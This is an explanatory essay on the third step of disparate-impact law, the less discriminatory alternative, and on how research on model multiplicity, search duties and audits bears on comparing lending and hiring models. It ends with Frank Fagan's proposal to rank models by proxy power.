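# Proxy power as a measure of less discriminatory alternatives

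## The disparate-impact test and its third step

Disparate impact is unjustified harm to a protected class from a practice that is neutral on its face, whatever the intent behind it. A protected class is a group that shares a trait, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination. The US Supreme Court first recognized disparate impact in employment law in 1971, and courts and agencies later extended it to housing and credit. Even if the defendant has a good reason for the practice, a plaintiff can win by showing that a different practice, called a less discriminatory alternative (LDA), would serve the same aim and harm the protected class less.

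For most of the doctrine's history, a less discriminatory alternative (LDA) was something like another written test or a shorter list of job requirements. Lenders, employers and landlords now make many of their decisions with statistical models, and a model has many close substitutes. To decide which of two models is less discriminatory, the legal scholar Frank Fagan has proposed comparing their "proxy power", roughly how much a protected trait explains a model's predictions indirectly, through the information the model receives. Whether such a score is suitable for this purpose depends on what the law requires of an alternative.

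A model is a formula, usually fitted to past cases, that turns information about a person into a prediction, such as the chance that a borrower will default. Its inputs are the variables it receives about each person, such as income, debts and years in the current job. A proxy is an input or combination of inputs that can stand in for a protected trait, as a ZIP code can stand in for race in a segregated city.

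### One lender, three steps

Suppose a mortgage lender uses a model that predicts default to decide which applications to approve. Race is not an input. In one year, the lender approves 1,400 of 2,000 white applicants (70%) and 490 of 1,000 Black applicants (49%).

At the first step the plaintiff has to show a disparity and tie it to a particular practice. The usual summary is the adverse impact ratio, the protected group's selection rate divided by the comparison group's selection rate:

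$$\frac{490/1000}{1400/2000} = \frac{0.49}{0.70} = 0.70$$

A ratio of 1 would mean equal approval rates. A ratio below 0.8 is the conventional warning sign. This "four-fifths rule" comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978. It is a rule of thumb for hiring that lenders have borrowed. No statute fixes a threshold, and courts also ask whether chance could explain the gap. Here it could not, because a difference of 21 percentage points among 3,000 applicants is about eleven standard errors. The plaintiff must still show that the model caused the gap, rather than, say, a branch manager's overrides.

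At the second step, the lender justifies the model. It might show that applicants with poor scores default more often and that only 4% of the loans it approves end in default. The ratio of 0.70 can't be used to rebut this evidence, because it gives every applicant equal weight, regardless of the risk of lending to them.

At the third step, the plaintiff produces an alternative. Suppose an expert refits the model with one input removed, and the new version approves 1,350 white applicants (67.5%) and 540 Black applicants (54%). The lender still makes 1,890 loans and 4% of them still go bad, but the ratio of Black to white approval rates rises to 0.54 / 0.675 = 0.80. The lender may then lose even though the original model was predictive and the lender had an honest reason to use it.

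If 4.1% of the new model's loans went bad instead, there would be about two more bad loans among 1,890. Whether the new model would still count as an alternative depends on the exact wording of the third step, which differs from statute to statute.

Unlike disparate treatment, disparate impact does not depend on motive. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, including through a stand-in chosen for that purpose. A lender that adds ZIP code to its model because ZIP code tracks race commits disparate treatment, and a court need not consider alternatives. If the lender instead adds ZIP code because it predicts default, and then approves fewer Black applicants, it faces a disparate-impact claim, even though the input and the approvals can be identical in both cases.

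### How the third step came into the law

The test in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) had no third step. Duke Power, a North Carolina utility, required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black workers. The lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, but the Supreme Court held that intent was not required, because Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal ban on employment discrimination, also covers "practices that are fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". An employer had a complete defense if it showed that a requirement related to job performance.

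*Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975) concerned tests at a paper mill. The Court said that even after an employer proves its test is job-related, the plaintiff may show that other tests "without a similarly undesirable racial effect" would also serve the employer's interest in good workmanship. Such a showing would be evidence that the employer was using its own test as a "pretext" for discrimination. The Court did not explain how well the alternative had to serve the employer. It also treated the alternative as evidence of motive, although *Griggs* had separated the doctrine from motive four years earlier. Lawyers are still arguing over both points in 2026.

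*Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988) extended disparate-impact claims to subjective decisions, such as a supervisor's choice of whom to promote. Justice O'Connor added that the cost and other burdens of an alternative bear on whether it would be "equally as effective" as the employer's practice, but only four justices supported that part of the opinion, so it is not a holding of the Court.

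A majority adopted that standard the next year in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*, a suit by nonwhite workers at Alaska salmon canneries. The majority required an alternative to be equally effective, with cost taken into account. It also reduced the employer's burden at the second step to producing some evidence of a business justification, and left the plaintiff to persuade the court that the justification failed. The majority reasoned that alternatives matter because an employer undercuts its claim to have acted for neutral reasons if it refuses a practice that works as well and harms the group less.

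Congress responded to *Wards Cove*, decided on June 5, 1989, with the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The Act wrote disparate impact into the text of Title VII for the first time and gave the plaintiff two ways to win. The plaintiff wins by demonstrating that a particular practice causes a disparate impact, if the employer fails to demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The plaintiff also wins by making a demonstration about an "alternative employment practice", if the employer "refuses to adopt" it. The Act defines "demonstrates" as meeting the burdens of both production and persuasion, so the employer now has to prove its justification, which reverses *Wards Cove*, and the plaintiff has to prove the disparity and the alternative.

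Congress did not define "alternative employment practice". It told courts to apply the concept under the law "as it existed on June 4, 1989", the day before the Supreme Court decided *Wards Cove*.

The law on June 4, 1989 certainly included *Albemarle*. If it also included the *Watson* plurality, an alternative has to be equally effective and its cost counts. If not, an alternative might only have to serve the employer's legitimate interest, perhaps a little less well. The Uniform Guidelines, also in force that day, set an intermediate standard. Where two procedures are "substantially equally valid", the employer should use the one with less adverse impact. Under the Guidelines, employers were also expected to look for alternatives whenever they studied a test's validity, so they were responsible for some of the searching even though the plaintiff bears the burden of proof.

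The words "refuses to adopt" are an odd fit, since the idea of refusal comes from *Wards Cove*, the case that the date was meant to exclude. They also leave unclear whether an employer can refuse an alternative that nobody offered. In *Adams v. City of Chicago* (2006), the federal appeals court in Chicago rejected a challenge to a police promotion exam because the officers had not shown that their alternative was available when the city made the promotions. A strict reading of the element rewards a defendant for not looking for alternatives, while a loose reading lets a plaintiff introduce at trial a practice that nobody had thought of before. The strict reading would be a serious obstacle in cases about models, because a plaintiff usually cannot build a rival model until the lawsuit has forced the defendant to hand over its data.

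### The same step in housing and credit

The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages as well as sales and rentals, so it governs the lender in the example. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Act permits disparate-impact claims. Before a court rejects a defendant's justification, the plaintiff must show that an available alternative would produce a smaller disparity and still serve "the entity's legitimate needs". The Court did not explicitly require the alternative to be equally effective, and it did not require the defendant to have refused to adopt it. The Court insisted on limits to disparate-impact claims, above all proof that the defendant's own policy caused the disparity, because it feared that defendants would otherwise adopt racial quotas to avoid lawsuits.

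The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has its own version of the test and has revised the third step twice. Under its 2013 rule, the plaintiff wins by showing that a different practice would discriminate less and could still serve the defendant's interests. A stricter 2020 rule required the alternative to be equally effective without materially greater cost. A federal court in Massachusetts blocked that rule before it took effect, and in 2023 HUD's *Discriminatory Effects Final Rule* restored the 2013 standard.

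The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its implementing regulation, Regulation B, cover credit in general, from car loans to credit cards. Until July 2026 Regulation B contained an "effects test", which its drafters took from *Griggs* and *Albemarle*. Under the official commentary, a neutral practice with a disproportionate impact could be unlawful unless it met a "legitimate business need" that "cannot reasonably be achieved as well" by means with a less disparate impact.

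| | Title VII | Fair Housing Act | Regulation B until July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Employment | Housing, including mortgages | All credit |
| The alternative must | Meet the law of June 4, 1989, perhaps "equally effective" | Serve the defendant's legitimate needs | Reasonably achieve the business need "as well" |
| Must the defendant have refused it? | Yes | No | No |
| Who proves the alternative | Plaintiff | Plaintiff | The commentary did not specify |

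Under HUD's current wording, the plaintiff has a good argument for the earlier model with two extra bad loans, since a 4.1% default rate could surely serve the lender's interest in sound lending. Under "equally effective", the lender has the stronger argument. Under the old Regulation B, the outcome would depend on the meaning of "reasonably".

### What is in force in December 2026

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. According to Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026), the order directs agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as they can. A president cannot repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court, but agencies control their own regulations, guidance and enforcement, and they have cut back all three.

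The largest cut to disparate-impact liability came in credit, where the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rewrote Regulation B, effective July 21, 2026. According to the challengers' account in Rouzer (2026), *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, the Bureau removed disparate-impact liability, narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, and prohibited certain lending programs aimed at disadvantaged groups. On October 29, the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued in federal court in Massachusetts to overturn the rule, which stands unless a court sets it aside. This was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

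Despite the rule, a private plaintiff can still argue that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself, without the regulation, supports disparate-impact claims, because the Supreme Court has never decided the question. But the Act has a safe harbor for anyone who follows an official Bureau rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A car lender sued over its model today would surely invoke the safe harbor. The mortgage lender in the example is more exposed, because the Fair Housing Act also applies to it.

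In January 2026 HUD proposed to delete its disparate-impact rule under the Fair Housing Act and leave the question to the courts. HUD (2026) still described the deletion as a proposal in a supplemental notice in August, and it had issued no final rule by early December, so the 2013 standard remains in the regulations. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026), HUD does not contend that disparate-impact claims are invalid, which would be hard to argue while *Inclusive Communities* stands. If HUD deletes the rule, courts will still recognize these claims but will no longer have the agency's detailed account of who must prove what.

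The main development in employment was an opinion that the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the executive branch on the law, addressed to the chair of the EEOC on June 9, 2026. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concludes that the EEOC's reading of the statute is unconstitutional and offers a narrower one. It does not declare the statute itself unconstitutional.

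The Office of Legal Counsel's argument starts from *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates outscored the others. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would otherwise face disparate-impact liability. The Office infers that the threat of liability pushes employers to decide by race, and that Title VII is constitutional only if disparate impact serves to "smoke out" likely intentional discrimination. It borrows this method from *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Court read part of the Voting Rights Act similarly and required people challenging an electoral map to draw another that met the state's legitimate aims "just as well".

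On this reading, employers only have to show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar practices are presumed to be job-related. Plaintiffs must plead and prove that the specific practice caused the disparity. They must also prove that an available alternative has less disparate impact and is equally effective, taking into account "the cost or other burdens". If the alternative's cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable", the plaintiff loses. This reasoning comes from the idea of "pretext" in *Albemarle*. An employer probably has a bad motive if it rejects an alternative with no downside, but probably not if the alternative is more expensive or less effective.

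The opinion concerns employment, so applying that standard to the lender is only an illustration. The model with a 4.1% default rate would clearly fail. The model with a 4% default rate might fail too, because replacing and revalidating a model costs money, and competent statisticians can nearly always find something to debate in a default forecast.

The requirement that an alternative be equally effective has support in the *Watson* plurality, which predates June 4, 1989, the date in the statute's clause on alternatives. But the Office of Legal Counsel takes the requirement from *Wards Cove* and cites the clause without mentioning the date. It also quotes the statute with "an equally effective" inserted in brackets before "alternative employment practice", though Congress did not write those words. The "reasonably debatable" bar is harder to defend, because Congress gave the plaintiff an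 ordinary burden of persuasion and the opinion cites no Title VII decision for a heavier one. The emphasis on motive is also awkward, because under the second route in the 1991 Act, liability follows from the alternative and the employer's refusal to adopt it, and intent is not an element.

A group of former EEOC officials, including the former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal on July 1. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), they object that Title VII has since 1964 forbidden practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, and that this language concerns effects. They add that the Office of Legal Counsel relies on Justice Scalia's solo concurrence in *Ricci*, and that *Callais* arose from deliberate, race-based redistricting. They also warn that employers will read the Office's opinion as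 permission to use AI screening tools without validating them.

The opinion does not bind courts. Husch Blackwell tells employers that it does not amend Title VII or override Supreme Court precedent, and that private plaintiffs can still sue. But executive branch officials by long practice treat the Office's opinions as controlling, so the opinion affects which cases the government brings and which guidance it keeps.

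The EEOC was already moving that way. CHRO Association's *EEOC Moves to Repeal Longstanding Safe Harbor for Voluntary Affirmative Action Plans* notes that it had closed investigations into disparate-impact claims. In July 2026, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, it rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, and on October 28 it withdrew its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records. The withdrawal that matters most for the third step, that of the Uniform Guidelines, is still pending. These decades-old hiring guidelines contain the four-fifths rule and an instruction to look for alternatives. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October that the agency had sent a proposed rescission of them to the White House for review. The National Law Review reports that a final rule is planned for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027,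 and that the other agencies that apply the Guidelines could continue to do so.

The effect of a federal withdrawal depends on who else can sue. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers organizations that receive federal money, and since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) only agencies have been able to enforce its disparate-impact rules. When the Justice Department deleted its rules in December 2025, nobody could bring those claims anymore. The Education Department did the same in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). By contrast, an applicant with a lawyer and a statistician can still bring the same claim under Title VII or the Fair Housing Act in December 2026 as in 2024, though without the government's help.

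States can bring claims too. On September 17, 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that federal and state civil-rights protections in housing, lending and employment remain enforceable and that they will enforce them (Smith 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). Some states have a third step of their own. California's housing statute, for example, directs courts to consider whether a feasible alternative would accomplish the defendant's purpose equally well or better with less discriminatory effect. States have also begun to apply disparate-impact law to models. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general used the state's consumer-protection powers to reach a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. The attorney general alleged that one input to Earnest's underwriting model, the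 average loan-default rate at the applicant's college, produced a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants.

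## What makes one model a less discriminatory alternative to another

Fair-lending cases usually settle before a court reaches the third step, as Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) note in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*. Judges have therefore said little about how to compare two statistical models, and researchers have supplied their own definitions. The simplest, from Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) in *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, compares a firm's current model, $h_0$, with a candidate replacement, $h'$.

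The disparity of a model, $\Delta(h)$, is the selection rate of the advantaged group minus that of the disadvantaged group. Its utility to the firm is

$$U(h) = \text{TPR}(h) - \lambda\,\text{FPR}(h)$$

For a lender, TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of applicants who would repay that the model approves. FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of applicants who would default that the model approves, and λ is the weight the lender puts on those bad approvals. The replacement is an LDA if

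$$U(h') \ge U(h_0) \quad\text{and}\quad |\Delta(h')| < |\Delta(h_0)|$$

Take the mortgage lender again. Suppose that 1,600 of its 2,000 white applicants and 700 of its 1,000 Black applicants would repay, and that λ is 3, so that one bad loan cancels the gain from about ten good ones. The lender's 1,890 loans include about 1,814 good ones and 76 bad ones:

$$U(h_0) = \frac{1814}{2300} - 3 \times \frac{76}{700} \approx 0.46$$

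The model with one input removed makes as many good and bad loans as the original model, so its utility is the same, but the gap in approval rates falls from 21 percentage points to 13.5. This makes it a less discriminatory alternative (LDA). If 4.1% of its loans went bad instead of 4%, its utility would be about 0.01 lower and it would not meet the definition.

### Disparity, effectiveness, cost and availability

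Caro and Nelson (2024), in *The Arity of Disparity*, say that traditional analysis of alternatives is concerned with one notion of fairness, equal screening decisions across groups. Even that notion can be measured in more than one way. If the lender tightened its standards and approved 40% of white and 24% of Black applicants, the difference in approval rates would shrink from 21 points to 16, but the adverse impact ratio would worsen from 0.70 to 0.60. The two measures always agree on which model has the smaller disparity when the total number of approvals stays the same.

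Measures based on errors can disagree with both. A lender with perfect foresight would approve exactly the applicants who would repay, which is 80% of the white applicants and 70% of the Black applicants. It could close that gap by turning away 200 creditworthy white applicants. This second policy is less discriminatory by selection rates but more discriminatory by how often each group's creditworthy applicants are rejected, because it rejects 12.5% of the white ones and none of the Black ones. Courts and agencies have mostly relied on selection rates, which have a practical advantage because a lender never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

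Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, count two models as equivalent in effectiveness if their performance differs by less than a threshold ε suited to the context. With an ε of 0.02 on the utility scale, the model with the 4.1% default rate becomes an LDA. They think existing law requires less than strict equality, and cite a 2021 bulletin in which the Federal Housing Finance Agency asked only that an alternative be comparably effective.

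The choice of performance measure can matter as much as the size of ε. If a firm requires alternatives to match its model's accuracy, false positive rate and profit per loan, fewer models qualify with each added requirement. Black and colleagues would therefore require the firm to justify its choice of measure as part of its business-necessity defense.

The cost of an alternative includes the performance a firm gives up and the expense of finding and installing a new model. In *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.* (1971), a federal appeals court held that avoiding some extra administrative expense does not justify a discriminatory practice. Other courts have rejected alternatives with high costs, particularly when it was unclear that they would reduce the disparity. The CFPB's 2015 action against Honda's finance arm and a similar one against Toyota's suggest that regulators once expected lenders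 to give up some revenue. The Bureau identified three alternatives to each company's policy of letting car dealers mark up interest rates, and all of them would have reduced interest income.

Availability is harder to establish for a model than for a written test. A rival test is either on the market or not, but anyone with the data can fit a new model after the fact. Whether the firm could have found that model in time depends on how many such models exist and how hard they are to find.

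### Why alternatives usually exist

Model multiplicity occurs when many models have about the same accuracy but decide individual cases differently. It arises because accuracy depends only on the number of mistakes, not on whom they affect. A model that is right about eight out of ten applicants makes two mistakes, which could affect any of 45 different pairs of applicants. In some cases, the model wrongly rejects two creditworthy members of the same group, while in others its mistakes are spread evenly across groups.

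Developers routinely come across models that are equally accurate but differ in disparity. Changing the inputs, the treatment of missing data or the random numbers used in training produces a slightly different model, often with the same accuracy. A developer who chooses among these models on accuracy alone is unlikely to pick the least discriminatory one. Black and colleagues conclude that when a model has a disparate impact, an equally accurate model with less disparate impact almost always exists.

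The conclusion is weaker than it may sound because some of the 45 placements are ones that no model could produce from the inputs it receives. The reduction in disparity may also be very small, and Black and colleagues concede that nobody can guarantee a large one. They expect the most room for improvement where error rates and disparities are both high, which they say is common in the areas that civil-rights law covers.

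They derive a duty to search from multiplicity. A defendant at the second step has to show that its model is in some sense necessary, and they argue that a model can't be necessary if reasonable effort would have turned up an equally accurate one that does less harm. The developer is also in the best position to search, because it already trains and compares many models and measuring disparity as well takes little extra work. A plaintiff usually lacks the data, the money and access to the model. They would therefore require the defendant to prove that it made a reasonable search as part of its justification, and still let the plaintiff offer an overlooked alternative at the third step. They cite *Lorillard* as a precedent because it required employers to show that no acceptable alternative existed.

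On this view, a firm conducting a reasonable search must ignore sunk costs, such as what it has already paid to deploy the worse model. It must make any investment that pays for itself, such as collecting an extra input that improves accuracy and reduces disparity. It must also follow practices that research has shown to work, spend more when the disparity is severe, and record why it stopped searching.

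The best-known real search for a less discriminatory model took place at Upstart, a lending company that uses machine learning and unconventional data about applicants. Upstart voluntarily accepted an independent monitor, who found that its model approved Black applicants at significantly lower rates than white applicants. The monitor then tested every subset of the model's inputs and adjusted its training settings. Several less discriminatory models performed within the margin of uncertainty of Upstart's own performance measure, and the monitor reasoned that they therefore served the company's purposes equally well.

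Upstart replied that the monitor's approach "would unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models" and declined to adopt it. The search had taken most of two years, and Upstart had changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement. Oddly, the monitor's standard also counts more alternative models as equal in performance when a firm tests on less data, because the margin of uncertainty is wider.

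Some critics object that choosing a model by its racial effects is itself a racial decision, which the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against affirmative action in college admissions would forbid. Black and colleagues answer that the ruling concerned decisions about individuals, whereas a developer who compares whole models does not treat any applicant differently because of race. They accept that training a model to equalize selection rates may raise legal concerns. In a 2026 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel worried that liability pushes employers to decide by race, which suggests that the executive branch would be harder to convince.

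### Four limits on the search

Laufer and colleagues accept that multiplicity makes alternatives common, and examine the limits of searching for them. Their statistical result concerns hindsight, since a firm chooses its model before it meets the applicants, while a plaintiff searches afterwards using the applicants' records. Among thousands of equally accurate models, some will by luck have narrowed the gap for those applicants, but nobody could have identified them in advance. If such a model counted as an LDA, almost every firm would be liable.

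Judging both models only on the data the firm had beforehand avoids hindsight, but it could let a plaintiff win with a model that no sensible lender would use. A model that memorizes past borrowers scores almost perfectly on them and badly on new ones. Laufer and colleagues therefore prefer to ask whether the firm's search was reasonable. If the firm trained several models by the same random procedure, it should have chosen the one with the best measured trade-off between utility and disparity. The firm did not have to foresee who would apply, though a plaintiff may ask whether its training data resembled the people it later judged.

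They also tested how well a simple search carries over to new people. They trained 10,000 models for each of several methods, drew up to 100 at a time, chose the one with the smallest selection-rate gap on one set of data, and measured it on another. On Adult, a standard dataset in which the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, the gap shrank for every method:

| Method | Change in gap, against the average model | Change in utility | How often the chosen model was the least disparate on new data |
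|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, retrained on resampled data | −4.5 points | −0.011 (not significant) | 73% |
| Logistic regression, retrained on resampled data | −1.7 points | −0.019 | 64% |
| Random forest, retrained on resampled data | −1.0 point | +0.012 | 37% |
| Random forest, new random seed | −0.6 points | +0.013 | 30% |

On German Credit, a much smaller dataset with little disparity to begin with, there was no significant reduction. The last column of the table matters for litigation because even a firm searching in good faith often passes over the model that later turns out to be least discriminatory. A rejected model in a firm's files is therefore poor evidence of bad faith, and punishing firms for such files would also discourage them from searching.

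The mathematical result asks when a gap is unavoidable. For a known population, Laufer and colleagues prove that a rule with no gap and at least the utility of the current model exists exactly when the current model's utility is no higher than

$$U^* = 1 - (r_1 - r_2)\,\min\left(\frac{n_1}{n_+},\ \lambda\,\frac{n_2}{n_-}\right)$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the advantaged and disadvantaged groups, $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of people who would and would not repay, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the groups' repayment rates. The formula starts from the utility of perfect foresight, which is 1, and subtracts the smallest loss of utility needed to close the gap. In the mortgage example, the lender could reject 200 creditworthy white applicants, which would lower utility by 200/2300, or about 0.09. Or it could approve 100 Black applicants who would default, which would lower utility by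 3 × 100/700, or about 0.43. The first loss is smaller, so $U^*$ is about 0.91.

The lender's actual utility is 0.46, so it cannot claim that a gap is mathematically unavoidable. But the theorem does not give the plaintiff a usable model, because the rule behind it relies on knowing who will repay and which group each person belongs to, and the rule may decide some cases at random.

The third limit is computational. A model has to treat applicants with identical inputs alike, so choosing a model amounts to choosing which types of applicant to approve. Each approved type contributes to both utility and disparity. With 40 types, there are about a trillion possible choices. Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether any choice is an LDA is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every case quickly. They also give a fast method that finds an LDA whenever the current model's disparity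 is more than $1+\epsilon$ times the lowest achievable disparity, where $\epsilon$ is small. This undercuts the defense that searching is too hard, since the only alternatives the method might miss are barely better than the current model. The method assumes the firm knows each type's true chance of repaying, which real firms have to estimate.

The last limit is that an LDA can harm the people the doctrine is meant to protect. A lender that charges high interest can profit from loans with a substantial risk of default, while borrowers who default may lose their homes. By making more such loans to Black applicants, the lender could narrow the gap and keep its profits but leave those applicants worse off. Laufer and colleagues show that a model that does this can satisfy their own definition of an LDA. They propose requiring that the alternative also do no worse on a second utility function,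 with a λ that reflects the borrower's losses. Because utility is linear in λ, a model that passes at two values of λ passes at every value in between, so the requirement adds little work even when nobody knows the borrowers' exact preferences.

### Finding the least discriminatory model in a simple class

An exhaustive search is possible for simple enough models. Gillis and colleagues study linear classifiers, in which each input adds or subtracts points and the lender approves anyone whose total passes a cutoff.

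Business necessity is defined here in terms of profit. If a lender loses $L$ on a default and earns $R$ on a repaid loan, it should approve an applicant whose chance of repaying is at least $L/(L+R)$. If a default loses all of a $10,000 loan and repayment earns $1,000 in interest, the cutoff is about 91%. Profit therefore depends on two kinds of error, rejecting people who would repay and approving people who would default, and an alternative model must do no worse on either. This is stricter than requiring equal accuracy, because a model could be just as accurate but less profitable if it rejected fewer people who would repay and approved more who would default.

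Within those limits, their program looks for the points system with the smallest disparity, for example the smallest worst-case gap between groups in the rejection of creditworthy applicants. Most methods for training fair models replace the true count of errors with a smoother approximation that is easier to optimize. Gillis and colleagues keep the exact count, which takes more computing but lets the program either produce a better model or prove that no linear model is better on the given data. An approximate method that finds no better model may have missed one. They also avoid models that decide partly at random, because a rejected applicant could reapply until approved.

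Less discriminatory models existed across the consumer-finance tasks tested. A proof that no such model exists would help a lender, but it would cover only linear models and the population in the data. A plaintiff could still propose another type of model or an input that the lender never collected.

Their method also differs from older searches, which looked mainly at a model's inputs. For instance, a lender might adjust the income input after noticing that gross income understates what elderly applicants can afford, because more of their income is untaxed. Gillis and colleagues think this approach is unlikely to find discrimination, or rule out alternatives, in a complex model with many inputs, because it doesn't measure how the inputs contribute to the disparity.

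### When a search may stop

Lenders complain that a duty to search for less discriminatory models has no end, since one more model might always be better. A financial-services blog objected that "no constraints or limits on this search have been proposed". *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) quotes this objection and proposes a stopping rule in response.

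The firm fixes a random training procedure and an accuracy requirement, then trains one model after another and keeps the one with the smallest gap. It should stop when the expected improvement from one more model falls below a threshold γ, the cost of training a model divided by the value of reducing the gap by one unit. The expected improvement is the chance that the next model beats the best so far, multiplied by how much it would win by. The margin can't exceed the current best gap, because a gap cannot shrink below zero. After $t$ models, the chance of an improvement is at most

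$$\bar p_t = 1 - \left(\frac{t-1}{\delta} + 1\right)^{-1/(t-1)}$$

where δ is the probability that this bound fails at any point in the search. Suppose δ is 5% and the best gap so far is 15 points. After 100 models, another would reduce the gap by at most 1.1 points on average, and after 1,000 models by at most 0.15 points. Because the bound holds at every step simultaneously, the firm can watch the results and decide when to stop without invalidating the guarantee. When it evaluates the models on limited data, the guarantee also needs an assumption about how far the apparent winners flatter themselves by luck.

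Hays and colleagues tried the rule on the Adult dataset, on employment data from Alabama and on mortgage data from New York. For each combination of dataset and method, they trained 5,000 models on a sample of 3,000 people, and repeated this on 45 samples. The gap between white and nonwhite people often varied by about 20 percentage points from model to model, while accuracy usually varied by less than five. After about 60 models, each new one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point. The rule generally required tens of models more than necessary, and even more on the mortgage data, but the extra models added little to the cost, at an estimated $0.00004 each.

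Real lenders train on hundreds of thousands or millions of records, so their retrained models would probably vary less and cost more to train. The bigger weakness is that the certificate covers only the procedure the firm chose. A lender that retrains the same model with new random numbers may soon prove that further retraining is pointless without trying to remove the input that drives the gap. Hays and colleagues present the rule as one part of a wider search, and a court would have to judge the rest of that search.

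### Showing that an alternative exists without building it

A plaintiff who challenges a very large model may be unable to train even one alternative. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, propose to estimate the best trade-off between prediction error and the selection-rate gap that a model of that size could achieve. They plot error against the gap, and the lowest error achievable at each gap forms a curve called the Pareto frontier. If a defendant's model lies well above that curve, the defendant could have reduced the gap without losing accuracy.

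They derive a formula for the frontier with seven unknown constants. The plaintiff trains small models with different penalties for disparity, fits the constants to the results, and extrapolates to the size of the defendant's model. Seven small models are enough in principle. The plaintiff also needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and the sizes of the defendant's model and dataset, but not a copy of the model.

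The evidence so far is limited. Cen and colleagues tested the formula on 10,000 artificial records with 20 inputs each, and varied the model's size but not the dataset's. The fitted curves followed the observed ones closely, but several sets of constants fit about equally well. Cen and colleagues suggest that a plaintiff may choose a curve lying entirely below the observed points, and a lower curve makes the defendant look worse. The theorem also covers models that receive the protected trait as an input, and assumes that the other inputs are unrelated to that trait. Lenders generally may not use race as an input, and their other inputs are related to it, so the frontier may include trade-offs that no lawful model can reach. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that a court might not accept such an estimate as proof, but expect that it could at least help a plaintiff obtain more data from the defendant.

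### What a score would have to do

*The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors. Every interviewee at a regulated lender described a dedicated fair-lending team, but firms searched for less discriminatory alternatives in widely different ways. The main pressure to do this work came from government examiners, whose role has become uncertain now that the CFPB has removed disparate impact from Regulation B.

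The lenders interviewed also check individual inputs, mainly to prevent disparate treatment. They ask whether an input has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness and whether it correlates strongly with a protected trait. This check can catch an obvious proxy for race, but it does not show which of two models approves more Black applicants.

A score based on what inputs reveal about race, such as proxy power, can serve the third step only if it ranks equally effective models by the disparity they cause. Whenever $U(h') = U(h_0)$, a lower score for $h'$ must mean that $|\Delta(h')|$ is smaller than $|\Delta(h_0)|$. If the score sometimes reversed that ranking, a court that relied on it could require a lender to adopt the model that turns away more of the protected class.

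## Fagan's proposal to compare models by proxy power

In *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, Fagan (2025) argues for using such a score. The title refers to the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-based admissions at Harvard. The Court warned that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly", but colleges may still recruit by family income or by the languages an applicant speaks, both of which correlate with race. Fagan complains that no clear legal test separates acceptable proxies from unacceptable ones, and he proposes one for admissions, lending and employment.

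### The argument

Fagan begins by separating a decision-maker's goal from the means of reaching it. He treats the legitimacy of the goal as a moral question and takes the answer as given. He then asks whether better means exist, which he considers a technical question. Courts consider this question at the third step of a disparate-impact case and when they decide whether a university's admissions policy is narrowly tailored to its purpose. Fagan thinks the two inquiries serve the same function, so one test can be used for both.

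He then sets intent aside. Suppose one army destroys a weapons plant, knowing that 100 civilians will die, and another bombs a residential district in order to kill 100. The first may be less culpable, but a lawmaker who wants to minimize harm would only ask whether precision missiles could destroy the plant while killing only 50 civilians. By the same reasoning, the law should favor the decision tool that achieves a legitimate goal with the least indirect discrimination, regardless of its user's intent.

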